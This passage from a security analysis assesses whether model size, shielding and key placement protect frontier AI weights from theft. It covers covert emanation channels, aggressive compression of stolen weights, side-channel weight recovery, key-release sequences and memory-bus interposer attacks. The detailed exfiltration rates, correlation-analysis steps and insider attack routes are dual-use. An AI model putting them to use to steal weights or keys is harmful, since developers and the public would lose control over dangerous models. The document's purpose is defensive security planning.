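| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kb/s | MIRI's estimate, for a path of 2 meters | Months |

Radio shielding does little against some of these channels. Ultrasound in the air bounces off a metal panel, but a device pressed against the metal can send sound through it. A thick steel wall can therefore carry a fast signal even though it blocks radio almost completely. The demonstrations through metal needed clean, flat surfaces, a gel between the device and the metal, and equipment on both sides. An attacker would have to place one device inside the hall and another on the far side of the wall, then carry the data onward from there.

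An attacker who can do all that may find it easier to store the weights on the hidden device and have someone carry it out. A transmitter is more useful when guards search everyone who leaves, or when the person who planted the device can't come back for it.

Guards, searches and inspections of incoming equipment therefore have to protect against hidden transmitters. If they fail, the size of the model delays the loss of the weights by a few days or weeks. This is a serious limitation for a design meant to withstand the most capable states, which are the attackers most likely to tamper with equipment before it arrives.

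### Shrinking the model

The tables so far are based on the thief sending every weight at 8 bits. He could halve the time by sending 4 bits per weight, a precision at which companies already run models to save memory. Using far fewer than 4 bits normally damages the model, because each weight becomes too imprecise.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can accept more damage from compression than a company can. A company wants a compressed model that runs efficiently as it is, while a thief only needs enough information to rebuild a working model later. He can also repair some of the damage with more training on his own computers.

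The researchers tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens (word fragments), about 0.01 percent of the original's training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. A model that started from random weights and received the same training scored no better than guessing, so the compressed model's ability came from its compressed weights.

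Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression. Against the 8-bit weights in the tables here, it is about sevenfold.

The results were worse for a larger model, Qwen2-7B, which scored 70.5 before compression, 65.5 at about 3 bits per weight and 48.5 at about 1.5 bits. Losing 22 points would make a stolen model much less useful, although the researchers gave this model only a twentieth as much repair training. They also suggest that Llama-3-70B might compress 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, but they base that figure only on how closely the compressed weights match the originals. They did not fully evaluate the compressed model, so nobody knows whether it would still work.

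The next table shows what these ratios would mean for the trillion-parameter model if they carried over to it.

| Bits per weight | Evidence that the model survives | At 133 b/s | At 5 kb/s | At 100 kb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Ordinary practice | 1,900 years | 51 years | 2.5 years |
| 4 | Common practice | 950 years | 25 years | 15 months |
| 1.15 | Exam scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 270 years | 7 years | 4 months |
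| 0.1 | Similarity of the weights only | 24 years | 8 months | 12 days |

Compression matters most at a few kilobits per second and above, where it could shorten a transfer from decades to years, or possibly months. The slowest channels remain too slow even with compression. Operators who rely on the size argument should therefore base their calculations on the smallest version of the model that a thief would still want. On present evidence, 1 to 2 bits per weight seems a reasonable planning assumption. The 0.1-bit figure is better treated as a sign that this number could fall.

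The thief has to compress the weights inside the hall, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that defenders might notice the extra computation. They also tried training a model to make its weights harder to compress, but this raised the cost to the thief by only 3 to 10 percent.

#### Smaller models

Many developers train small models to imitate their large ones, a process called distillation. A distilled model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, is 32 billion bits. It would take 74 days to leak at 5 kb/s and less than 4 days at 100 kb/s. It would be less capable than the original, but it may contain a good part of what made the original valuable.

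A thief might also distill a small model himself on the company's hardware, but he would have to use a large amount of accelerator time without anyone noticing. The more practical concern for the operator is that a hall safe for the flagship model may not be safe for the smallest model running beside it, because the size argument applies to each model separately.

### Many transmitters at once

If a thief can divide a model among a thousand independent channels, the transfer takes a thousandth of the time. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a study of theft over the network, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. Such an attack could finish before anyone had time to intervene.

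Physical channels are harder to multiply because they interfere with one another, but it is possible with purpose-built hardware. In *High-Rate Ultrasonic Through-Wall Communications Using MIMO-OFDM*, researchers placed seven pairs of ultrasound devices close together on a steel barrier 40 mm thick. Once they had dealt with the crosstalk between the pairs, the theoretical capacity grew in proportion to the number of pairs.

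The number of receivers probably limits how fast malware can leak data by radio. A thousand infected servers, each sending 100 kb/s, could in theory move the trillion-parameter model in 22 hours, but the thief would need about a thousand antennas, each within a few meters of its own server. With a single antenna outside the building, all the servers share one band, and the Shannon-Hartley limit applies to their combined signal. If that signal is well above the noise, a thousand times more power adds only about 10 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. If it is far below the noise, the rate grows roughly in proportion to the power, but from a very low starting point.

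Power cables are a weaker spot. MIRI estimates that commercial filters typically let through a band several kilohertz wide, and it counts 64 power cables for a group of eight racks. At 10 to 67 kb/s per cable, the whole group could leak at most 640 kb/s to 4.3 Mb/s, enough to send the trillion-parameter model in three weeks to five months. No one has shown that malware can get close to this rate. Software that signals through a power line has been measured at 1 kb/s, and the receiver has to be attached to the line. Still, the estimate is a reason for an operator with a limited budget to look at the power cables early.

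### Staying long enough to finish

The size of the weights only slows theft, so the protection it gives depends on whether defenders find the malware or the receiver before the transfer finishes. In a simple model used by Brown and colleagues, defenders have the same chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, and a thief who needs *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵀ*.

The researchers assume a 0.1 percent daily chance of detection, which they describe as highly dependent on the situation. At that rate, a thief would have a 40 percent chance of completing the 2.5-year transfer at 100 kb/s and about a one in 100 million chance of completing the 51-year transfer at 5 kb/s. If the daily chance of detection were ten times higher, at 1 percent, the 2.5-year transfer would succeed about once in 11,000 attempts, but a compressed version that took four months would still succeed about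 a quarter of the time.

The model leaves out a thief's trade-off between speed and secrecy. A busier transmitter leaks data faster but is easier to notice. Xiao and colleagues found that their rate fell roughly in proportion when the software used less of the GPU.

Detection protects weights far better than it protects keys, because a key leaks in full before anyone could react. Defenders who discover a transfer of weights after six months can stop it, and an incomplete model is worth much less than a complete one.

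The company can also change the weights during the transfer. If a developer updates its model every few months, the thief must either keep a frozen copy somewhere in the hall or collect pieces from different versions. Brown and colleagues tested a deliberate form of this, in which the operator regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's behavior. A thief could undo much of the rearrangement mathematically. The researchers made one layer useful again with little training, but rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

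### How long a stolen model stays valuable

A transfer that takes 51 years is harmless because nobody will want today's model by then. It is less clear whether a two-year transfer is harmless. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a model leaked over months or years may no longer be valuable once the thief has it, but they give no figures for how quickly the value falls.

An operator can get around this gap by choosing a period and calculating the leak rate a thief would need to steal the model within it. For the trillion-parameter model and a period of one year, that rate is about 250 kb/s at 8 bits per weight, 36 kb/s at 1.15 bits and 3 kb/s at 0.1 bits. If the model will be obsolete in three months, each rate is four times higher. MIRI's tolerable leak of 5 kb/s is therefore safe by a factor of seven over one year at 1.15 bits per weight, but it would not be safe if compression to 0.1 bits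 turned out to work.

The right period depends on who is stealing the model. A commercial rival would gain little from a model that was two years behind the market, but a government whose own developers were three years behind would still gain from it. So would a government that wanted a particular dangerous capability, because a model that can help design a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out. Since the proposal is meant to guard against such attackers, it would be unwise to assume that the model will lose its value within a year.

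### The same argument in the SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies the size argument to the network. Its control SC-7(10) calls for hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long even if nobody detected the attempt. The draft leaves operators to choose the limit based on the size of the model and the threats they expect.

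According to the draft, this depends on the model being substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. If it isn't, the operator needs other controls. To help meet this condition, the draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results before they leave.

The condition can be restrictive. Suppose an operator wants leaking the trillion-parameter model, at 8 bits per weight, to take at least ten years. The whole enclave would then be limited to about 25 kb/s, or roughly 500 words of plain text per second. If the operator assumes that a thief can compress the weights to 1.15 bits each, the limit falls to about 76 words per second. This might be enough for a research group that uses the model internally, but it would be far too little for a service with millions of customers.

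SC-7(10) limits network traffic but not emanations. If malware in the hall can also send 100 kb/s by radio, a network limit of 25 kb/s achieves very little. An operator who relies on the size argument has to add up the capacity of every route out of the hall, physical and digital, and compare the total with the size of the model. The network figure is easy to verify because a device enforces the limit, but the physical figure is an estimate that can rise whenever someone discovers a faster channel.

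For halls that serve outside customers, the network will probably remain the larger leak. Rinberg and colleagues rerun some requests on a trusted machine to detect data hidden in a model's answers. In their example, this increases the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. Even then, the network could leak up to about 460 kb/s, which is faster than any of the software-only radio channels above. Heavy shielding around such a hall would do little to protect the weights until the operator had reduced the network leak much further.

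Small secrets also leak despite this kind of limit. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a more sensitive detector. Even over 250 responses, it missed some attacks that leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token. They concluded that such low rates could slow the theft of weights enough to matter but would not protect small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the trillion-parameter model would take about 270 trillion tokens of output, while leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,500.

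## What accelerators reveal through their own emissions

The leak rates so far assume that someone has put a transmitter in the hall. Without one, an eavesdropper can only pick up what the chips emit while they run the model. Each weight only slightly changes the current that a multiplication draws, and thousands of other multiplications run at the same time, so the eavesdropper never receives the weights as a stream of bits. Dividing the model's size by a transmission rate is therefore a poor way to estimate how long it would take to recover them.

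### How correlation analysis works

Correlation analysis is the usual way to recover a secret from such a faint signal. Researchers first used it against smart cards and other encryption hardware. An attacker takes these steps:

1. He records many operations that use the same secret with different inputs, and notes the inputs.
2. He picks an intermediate result that depends on a known input and on only a small part of the secret, such as one weight.
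3. For every possible value of that part, he calculates what the result would have been in each recording and predicts the emission. The simplest prediction counts the ones in the binary result. Another counts the bits that flip when the result overwrites the previous value, because each flip takes a pulse of current.
4. He keeps the guess whose predictions rise and fall most closely with the recordings, and moves on to the next part of the secret.

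Suppose a chip multiplies the inputs 1, 2, 5 and 7 by a secret weight of 3, and its emission is exactly proportional to the number of 1 bits in the product.

| Guess | Products | Ones in each product | Correlation with the emission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 6, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4, 8, 20, 28 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 25, 35 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 6, 12, 30, 42 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |

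The guess of 6 ties with the correct one because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. The attacker can usually break the tie at the next step, when the chip adds the product to another number. Real recordings contain noise, so the attacker needs far more than four traces. The number needed generally rises in proportion to the noise power divided by the signal power.

The method is powerful because it splits the secret into parts. A 128-bit AES key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, but an attacker who works byte by byte has to try only 256 values for each of 16 bytes. A neural network can be split in a similar way because each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products one or a few at a time. An attacker who knows the inputs and the sum so far can guess the next weight.

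### What a single recording shows

Some facts about a model can be found in the chip's emissions without correlation analysis. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, ran 15 well-known image-recognition networks on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as robots and cameras. One trace from a probe above the chip was enough to identify the network. Different families of networks produced different patterns, and similar networks ran for different lengths of time. The researchers had slowed the chip to 76 MHz, and their attacker knew in advance that the network was one of the 15.

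Emissions from an accelerator can also reveal how much text a language model is generating. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, while it ran a small version of the Llama model. Each generated token appeared as a separate stretch of the signal. Larger batches, in which the card processes several requests together, took visibly longer, though not in proportion to their size. An eavesdropper could count tokens and estimate the load without recovering any of the model's weights.

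*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports extracting output tokens and users' prompts from models on edge devices. *Energon* (2025) infers the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, from a single trace of a GPU's power or temperature. These readings are available without special privileges, apparently through software, so the attacker would need a program on the machine rather than an antenna.

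Adnan Siraj Rakin, a side-channel researcher, writes on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architecture, that side channels have successfully recovered model architectures, but that no existing one can reliably recover weights at the scale of a large language model.

### Weights from small computers

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to recover a neural network's weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. They took the heatsink off a Jetson Nano, cooled the board with a fan, and placed a probe between two capacitors beside the chip. They targeted EfficientNet-B0, an image network whose weights they had set at random. Recording the traces took ten days, and aligning them took another day or two. With at most 20 million traces, they recovered weights from the first two layers.

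They also attacked a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano. An average of 300,000 traces per weight was enough to recover the first layer's weights, partly because they had only 8 bits instead of 16. Processing 16 inputs together instead of one raised the requirement to just 500,000. More parallel work did not hide the weights on this small GPU, which can run only a limited number of operations at once.

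After the recording, calculating each 16-bit weight took about six minutes. A single analysis machine would therefore need about 60 years for EfficientNet-B0's 5.3 million weights and 11 million years for a trillion-parameter model. The work is easy to split among machines, but even 100,000 of them would need more than a century for the larger model. Horvath and colleagues considered extracting all of EfficientNet-B0's weights beyond their own resources but within those of a well-funded company or state.

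*Kraken* made the close-range attack much more efficient, and did so on Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplication circuits that large models rely on. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and threads in a group often multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same moment. BarraCUDA predicted the emission of one thread and treated the rest as noise. The newer attack adds up the predictions:

*P = Σ HD(old sumᵢ, new sumᵢ)*

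*HD* is the number of bits that flip when a new sum overwrites an old one, and the total runs over the 16 inputs that share a weight. Adding them together makes more of the emission count as signal. Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on a Jetson Orin Nano, reporting averages of 100,000 and 300,000 traces. In one example, combining three such groups reduced the number of traces to about 10,000. They had to choose the inputs, setting three of every four to zero so that only one weight affected each result.

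The results on the RTX 4090 were more tentative. The antenna stood 100 cm from the chip, behind glass, and recorded two million traces. In each of three of the model's matrices, the researchers searched for one weight among 5,106 candidates, assuming they already knew the other seven weights that the chip combines with it in one step. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Without the seven known weights, the search could grow to about 18 trillion combinations for each weight. Horvath and colleagues conclude that weights leak at this distance, but that exploiting the leak is not yet practical. They also expect metal shielding to stop it.

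| Experiment | Target | Position of the probe or antenna | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CNN architecture extraction* | Jetson Nano | Above the chip | 1 | Which of 15 networks was running |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | Beside the chip | Up to 20 million | Weights from two layers |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | Beside the chip | Up to 3 million | Weights from one layer |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano | At the bare chip | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | All 288 weights of one layer |
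| *Kraken* | RTX 4090 | 100 cm away, through glass | 2 million | Partial evidence about single weights |

### Why weights are harder to recover than keys

These experiments stopped after a layer or two. The BarraCUDA team expected deeper layers to need no more traces than early ones with 16-bit weights, but probably more with 8-bit weights. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), three of whom had worked on BarraCUDA, tested whether an attacker could continue to the end of a network. They simulated a perfect eavesdropper who knows the architecture and every input, and whose noiseless traces contain the exact number of ones or bit flips at every step.

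| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 for the exact key |
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 weights | 5,000 for a working copy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | 20,000 for a working copy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | 200,000 were not enough |

The figures for the networks refer to copies that classify images about as well as the originals. Recovering the exact weights is much harder, and some weights of the 8-layer network were still wrong after 150,000 traces.

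Depth seems to matter more than size. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but almost twice as many layers. Within VGG-11, an approximate recovery took 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. If the number of traces needed doubled with every layer, forty more layers would multiply it by about a trillion. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. The trend comes from image networks, so it isn't a forecast for language models, but it explains why Qaiss and colleagues doubt that their methods would work on large ones. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 alone used about 2,400 GPU-hours, worth more than $5,000.

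#### Rounding and falling variety

Rounding is one cause. Most neural networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the gap between neighboring numbers grows with their size. In the 16-bit format the researchers simulated, the gap is about 0.001 between 1 and 2, but about 0.008 between 8 and 16. If the running sum is 8 and the next product is 0.003, the sum stays at 8. A slightly different weight would also leave it at 8, so the attacker can't use that trace to distinguish the two weights. Neighboring candidates for the second weight in a sum gave identical results on about half of the inputs, rising to nearly all of them for weights late in a long sum.

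AES behaves very differently because it scrambles data by design. Changing one bit of a key guess flips about half the bits of the result on average, so a wrong guess predicts a clearly different emission.

The other cause is that the data becomes less varied as it moves through a network. An image classifier has to give the same answer for thousands of different cat photographs, so it discards detail, and many values in its deeper layers are zero. Correlation analysis needs varied data. If every input in the example with the secret weight of 3 had been 2, each guess would have predicted a constant emission, and the attacker would have learned nothing. Qaiss and colleagues got better results with real photographs than with random inputs because the photographs produced more variety in the deeper layers.

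Both causes may be weaker in language models. In the *Kraken* experiments, the RTX 4090 running Llama multiplied 16-bit numbers but added the products in a 32-bit format, which loses much less to rounding. A model that chooses the next word from a large vocabulary probably also keeps more variety in its deeper layers than one that chooses among ten labels. Qaiss and colleagues also suggest that models using integers might be easier to attack, but they did not test any.

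#### Approximate copies and realistic noise

An attacker doesn't need the exact weights. Small errors tend to disappear as the network runs, because rounding removes some of them and many networks replace negative values with zero. Some of the weights that an attacker can't recover from the traces, such as those whose input is always zero, aren't needed for the copy to work. A partial copy can also be useful, because an attacker who recovers the early layers can keep them and train the rest with less data than training a whole network takes.

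Rakin also argues that attackers should aim for a model that behaves like the original. He suggests collecting coarse facts, such as how many weights are zero or how many bits each one has, and filling in the rest through training. Attackers would then need much less information from the side channel, but they would need suitable training data and their own computers.

The advantage of approximate copying shrinks quickly once the traces contain noise. Qaiss and colleagues added random noise to the simulated bit counts for the 8-layer network. With a standard deviation of 4 bits, they needed about 200,000 traces to make a working copy. At 8 bits they needed 400,000, and at 16 bits even 800,000 were not enough.

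Real measurements are much noisier. By matching their simulation to BarraCUDA's results, the researchers estimated that the noise had a standard deviation of 850 bits. The number of ones in a random 16-bit value has a standard deviation of only 2, so the noise had about 180,000 times the power of the signal, even with the probe right beside the chip. At this noise level, an attack using 12.24 million traces recovered 33.9 percent of the first-layer weights in a trained EfficientNet-B0 and 1.74 percent of those in the second layer. BarraCUDA had done better partly because the weights it attacked were random and its analysis used the true values of earlier weights instead of its own guesses.

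### From the laboratory to the hall

None of these experiments used a data-center GPU. An operator has to judge how the results would change with distance, unknown inputs, and thousands of chips running at once.

Distance makes the attack much harder. Moving the antenna in the RTX 4090 test from 1 meter to 30 meters would cut the received power by a factor of 900, so the attacker would need about 900 times as many traces, or 1.8 billion. If each took 10 milliseconds, recording them would take about seven months. Adding 20 dB of shielding would increase this to 57 years. The attacker would still get only the same partial evidence about individual weights that the test produced at 1 meter.

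This estimate is rough because a directional antenna would recover some of the lost signal, and if most of the noise came from the chip itself, the shielding would weaken the noise too. But it shows why light shielding is more useful here than against malware with a strong transmitter. In the earlier covert-channel example, the first 20 dB only halved the leak rate because the signal started far above the noise. A side-channel signal is usually far below the noise, so every 10 dB of shielding multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs by about ten.

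The listener also has to know the inputs. If the hall serves the public, he can submit his own prompts as a customer, but he won't normally know which machine handles them, when, or what other requests share the batch. He can't submit prompts to a model that the company uses only internally. During training, each update changes the weights, so he can't combine millions of traces of the same weights.

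Neighboring chips add noise. The old rule that stations should run ten teletypewriters at once relied on the same effect. If signals from a thousand similar GPUs reach an attacker's antenna with equal strength, 999 of them interfere with the one he wants. *Kraken* is a reason for some caution, because it turned parallel work inside one chip from noise into signal. An attacker could in theory do the same with many servers running copies of one model, but he would have to know what each server was processing and align their signals to within a tiny fraction of a second. That is much harder than the task in *Kraken*, where some leakage tests on the RTX 4090 used batches of 32 or 128 copies of the same input.

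Horvath and colleagues expect their close-range attack to carry over to data-center GPUs at a higher cost, possibly with a separate probe for each of the chip's processing blocks, of which a large GPU has more than a hundred. Needing that many probes would make the attack difficult even for a spy with access to the rack, and the method offers little to someone outside the building. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, warn that new AI chips reach the market before anyone fully understands their side channels. Operators should therefore measure emissions from their own hardware and repeat the measurements when they replace it.

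On present evidence, the proposal's premise about weights holds up well against a passive listener outside the hall. The listener would have to reconstruct the weights from faint, overlapping effects, which is much harder than receiving them from a transmitter, the case the size argument assumes. The premise is less secure for adapters, which contain far fewer weights.

The same evidence makes it more important to keep keys out of the hall. AES has neither of the features that protect weights, and an attacker can use ciphertext he has already copied as the known data for his analysis. He may also have plenty of operations to record, since a one-terabyte checkpoint encrypted under a single key involves 62.5 billion of them, about 5,000 times the number of traces in the simulation with realistic noise. He would still have to isolate individual operations on very fast hardware, and designers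 have had decades to develop countermeasures for AES. But the difficulties that stopped the simulated eavesdropper partway through ResNet-18 would not protect a key.

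## Which keys must enter the hall for the model to run

The chips compute on decrypted weights, so a key that decrypts the weights has to reach the hall every time the operator loads a model. The proposal's second premise, that small secrets can stay inside the key enclave, is therefore false as stated. The operator can still choose which keys enter the hall, how long they stay there and what else they can decrypt.

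### From the disk to the accelerator

Confidential computing makes it possible to hand over a key without trusting the server's operating system or its administrators. It creates a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose memory other software cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, gives a reference sequence for releasing the key. With an HSM in the key enclave, it works like this:

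1. As the server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The TEE generates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs an attestation document containing the fingerprints and the public half of the pair.
3. The server copies the encrypted checkpoint from storage. It sends the attestation document and the wrapped data-encryption key to the key enclave over an encrypted connection.
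4. A key service, the software in front of the HSM, checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved programs. If they match, the HSM unwraps the data-encryption key and encrypts it with the temporary public key.
5. The TEE opens this message with the private half of the pair and now has the data-encryption key.
6. The TEE decrypts the weights, which end up in the clear in the accelerator's memory.

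The sequence hides the key from everything between the HSM and the TEE, including a compromised operating system. But it also puts the 32-byte key that decrypts the checkpoint into a machine in the hall. The TEE can erase the key once the weights have loaded, but the weights stay in memory for as long as the model runs. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that NVIDIA's H100 protects its memory with access controls instead of encrypting it.

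Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to connect the accelerator, and the choice determines which chips handle the key.

| Arrangement | Chip that holds the data-encryption key | What crosses the connection to the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator decrypts the checkpoint | Accelerator | The checkpoint, still encrypted |
| The CPU decrypts it and re-encrypts it for the accelerator | CPU | Weights encrypted with a session key |
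| The CPU decrypts it for an accelerator without a TEE | CPU | Weights in the clear |

Decrypting only in the accelerator exposes the key in the fewest places. Sending weights unencrypted exposes the most, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement isn't fully secure. Many current systems rely on the CPU. When NVIDIA announced the general release of its confidential computing for eight-GPU servers, it required a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which are both TEE technologies.

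### The keys in the hall

The data-encryption key is only one of the secrets that a protected hall uses. The table assumes that the CPU handles the checkpoint's key.

| Secret | Where it is | What a thief could do with it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-encryption key | CPU, while the model loads | Decrypt a copied checkpoint | As long as a copy exists |
| Temporary private key | TEE, during the key release | Open the message containing the data-encryption key, if he recorded it and got through the connection's own encryption | As long as he has the recording |
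| Session keys | CPU, accelerator and network equipment | Decrypt recorded traffic | As long as he has the recording |
| Chip-to-chip link keys | Accelerators and switches | Decrypt recorded traffic between chips | As long as he has the recording |
| Memory-encryption keys | CPU | Decrypt memory contents that he has captured | Usually until the server restarts |
| Identity and attestation keys | CPU and accelerator | Pose as an approved machine | Up to the life of the chip |
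| Administrators' credentials | Workstations, smart cards and login tokens | Change who may receive keys | Until someone revokes them |

The link keys are probably the least useful to a thief who wants the weights. To use one, the thief would first have to tap a cable inside the rack and record the enormous volume of traffic between accelerators.

Identity keys are much more dangerous. The manufacturer embeds a key in each chip, and the chip uses it, directly or through other keys, to sign attestation documents. Someone with a copy of the key can sign a document that describes approved software and contains his own public key. If he can reach the key service, the HSM will encrypt the data-encryption key with that public key, and he can decrypt it. Shielding the HSM can't prevent this, because the HSM is working correctly.

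Some keys don't need to enter the hall. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires accelerators in a Weight Enclave to run only signed code. The accelerators need the public key to check the signatures, but the private signing key can stay in the key enclave. An operator should keep it there, because a thief who had it could sign a program that leaks weights, and the accelerators would run it.

### RAND's advice would move another key into the hall

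RAND recommends confidential computing from Security Level 4 (SL4) upward, with the weights' key kept inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this effectively requires running the key service in the same TEE as the model. The long-lived key would then be in the accelerator hall, whereas the proposal is meant to keep it in a shielded key-management room.

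An SL5 operator has to protect keys from both an administrator who can give orders to an outside key service and an eavesdropper in the parking lot. The design that keeps the key inside the TEE protects it from the administrator, and the one that keeps it inside a shielded room protects it from the eavesdropper.

In RAND's version, a power failure could also destroy the only copy of the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a key service inside one may have to run without interruption and keep its keys in encrypted memory. The operator would need a backup outside the TEE, with the same kind of protection as the root key in the key enclave.

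A compromise would be to put a TEE inside the key enclave to generate the storage keys and release them, or the weights, only to approved machines in the hall. This departs from a strict reading of RAND's rule, because the weights would pass between two TEEs, but it keeps the long-lived keys behind both the TEE and the enclave's shielding.

### A key is useless without the ciphertext

The size argument applies to the weights but not to the key that decrypts them. A thief who already has the encrypted checkpoint needs only the key, so the keys in the hall are the proposal's weakest point.

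A thief who captures a key also needs the ciphertext, which he has to copy from a disk, a backup or a fast network. Needing both lowers the risk, but by less than multiplying the two annual chances would suggest. As an invented example, a thief might have a 2 percent chance each year of copying the ciphertext and an independent 5 percent chance of capturing its key. If both had to happen in the same year, he would have about a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding within five years. But he can keep whichever he gets first, so if the operator uses the same key throughout, his chance rises to about 2.2 percent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this problem "harvest now, decrypt later".

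The events may not be independent either, because some people are well placed to get both.

| Thief | How he gets the ciphertext | How he gets the key | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage administrator | Copies the files | From an accomplice with a receiver near the hall | Separate staff for storage and servers |
| Backup thief | Takes an old drive | Waits for the hall to load a checkpoint with the same key | Different keys for backups |
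| Someone who intercepts a shipment | Copies the drive and sends it on | Listens when the receiving hall loads it | A separate key for each shipment, which never enters the hall |
| Someone with a network tap | Records the checkpoint as it loads | Listens during the same load | Guarded fiber and a second layer of encryption |
| Malware in the hall | Already has access | May be able to read it from memory | A limit on outgoing traffic, which stops the ciphertext but not the key |
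| Administrator with broad rights | Opens the storage system | Changes the key policy | Separate accounts and two-person approval |

An intercepted shipment is the most worrying case for an SL5 operator, because drives shipped between Weight Enclaves can carry complete copies of the ciphertext. Intelligence services have the staff to open a package and reseal it. If the receiving hall uses the same data-encryption key that protects the drive, malware there could send the key to a nearby antenna in a fraction of a second.

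A network tap is harder to exploit. A server that reads 10 gigabytes per second loads one terabyte in 100 seconds, so the tap has to record at that speed and store the result. Someone then has to collect the recorder or connect it to a fast line out of the building. If the storage and the accelerators are in the same guarded facility, this is about as difficult as smuggling out a disk.

Malware that can read the data-encryption key may also be able to read the weights, but it would send the key because the key is smaller. The key is useful only if an accomplice has the encrypted weights, so malware in the hall and an unguarded backup are much more dangerous together than either would be alone.

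In one of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's examples, a model owner keeps both the encrypted weights and the key service with the same cloud provider, and an attacker takes over the owner's administrator account. The attacker finds the files and the key that protects them, then edits a policy to gain permission to decrypt. Separate accounts protect against this attack better than shielding does, because the attacker doesn't need to intercept emanations.

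### What confidential computing covers

NVIDIA has extended the protection with each generation of hardware, mainly by encrypting more of the connections between chips.

| Hardware | What it protects | Gap or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Single H100 | Traffic between CPU and GPU, and access to GPU memory | GPU memory is not encrypted |
| Eight H100s or H200s | Eight GPUs and four switches, with attestation for both | No encryption on the GPU links, which improves speed |
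| HGX B200 and B300 servers | Up to eight GPUs, with encrypted links | The CPU has to be trusted for some protections |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and all the links between them | This is a description of the product, not a security test |

The Blackwell figures come from NVIDIA, which also reports that protected inference reaches up to 98 percent of normal speed. VentureBeat describes the Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, as the first to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the system's performance as close to unencrypted. Speed is therefore becoming a weaker reason to leave the links unencrypted, but encrypting them puts more keys in the hall. A 72-GPU rack would need 2,556 keys if every pair of GPUs had its own.

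From public documentation, Jang concluded that Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips had no comparable protection on the accelerator itself, though both companies provide other safeguards around it. If a developer uses several kinds of chip, its key-release rules may work fully on only one of them.

Even the protected GPUs leave some information exposed. Jang lists unencrypted control messages on the H100 and timing patterns in memory transfers. The design is also hard for outsiders to check. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs it from scattered documents and experiments on the GPU's kernel module, the only open-source component, and offers reasoned guesses about the parts the experiments couldn't reach. An operator who wants to know where each key is stored will probably have to get that information from NVIDIA under contract.

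Physical attack is the largest gap. According to the SL5 draft, commercial threat models for these accelerators exclude it, and on Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the CPU. A vendor that doesn't promise protection against a probe on the circuit board is unlikely to promise it against an antenna outside the building.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in 2025 showed how much a server's security depends on controlling physical access to it. In each, researchers put a small circuit board called an interposer between the server's memory and its processor.

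SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes an interposer that only monitored the traffic and was made from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. The researchers used it against SGX, an older Intel TEE. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they recovered a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

Battering RAM was an active attack. Its interposer cost less than 50 euros and altered signals to give the processor access to protected memory. According to KU Leuven, one of the universities involved, the attack worked on Intel and AMD servers and left no trace. The university says an attacker could get access to the motherboard through data center maintenance staff, for example.

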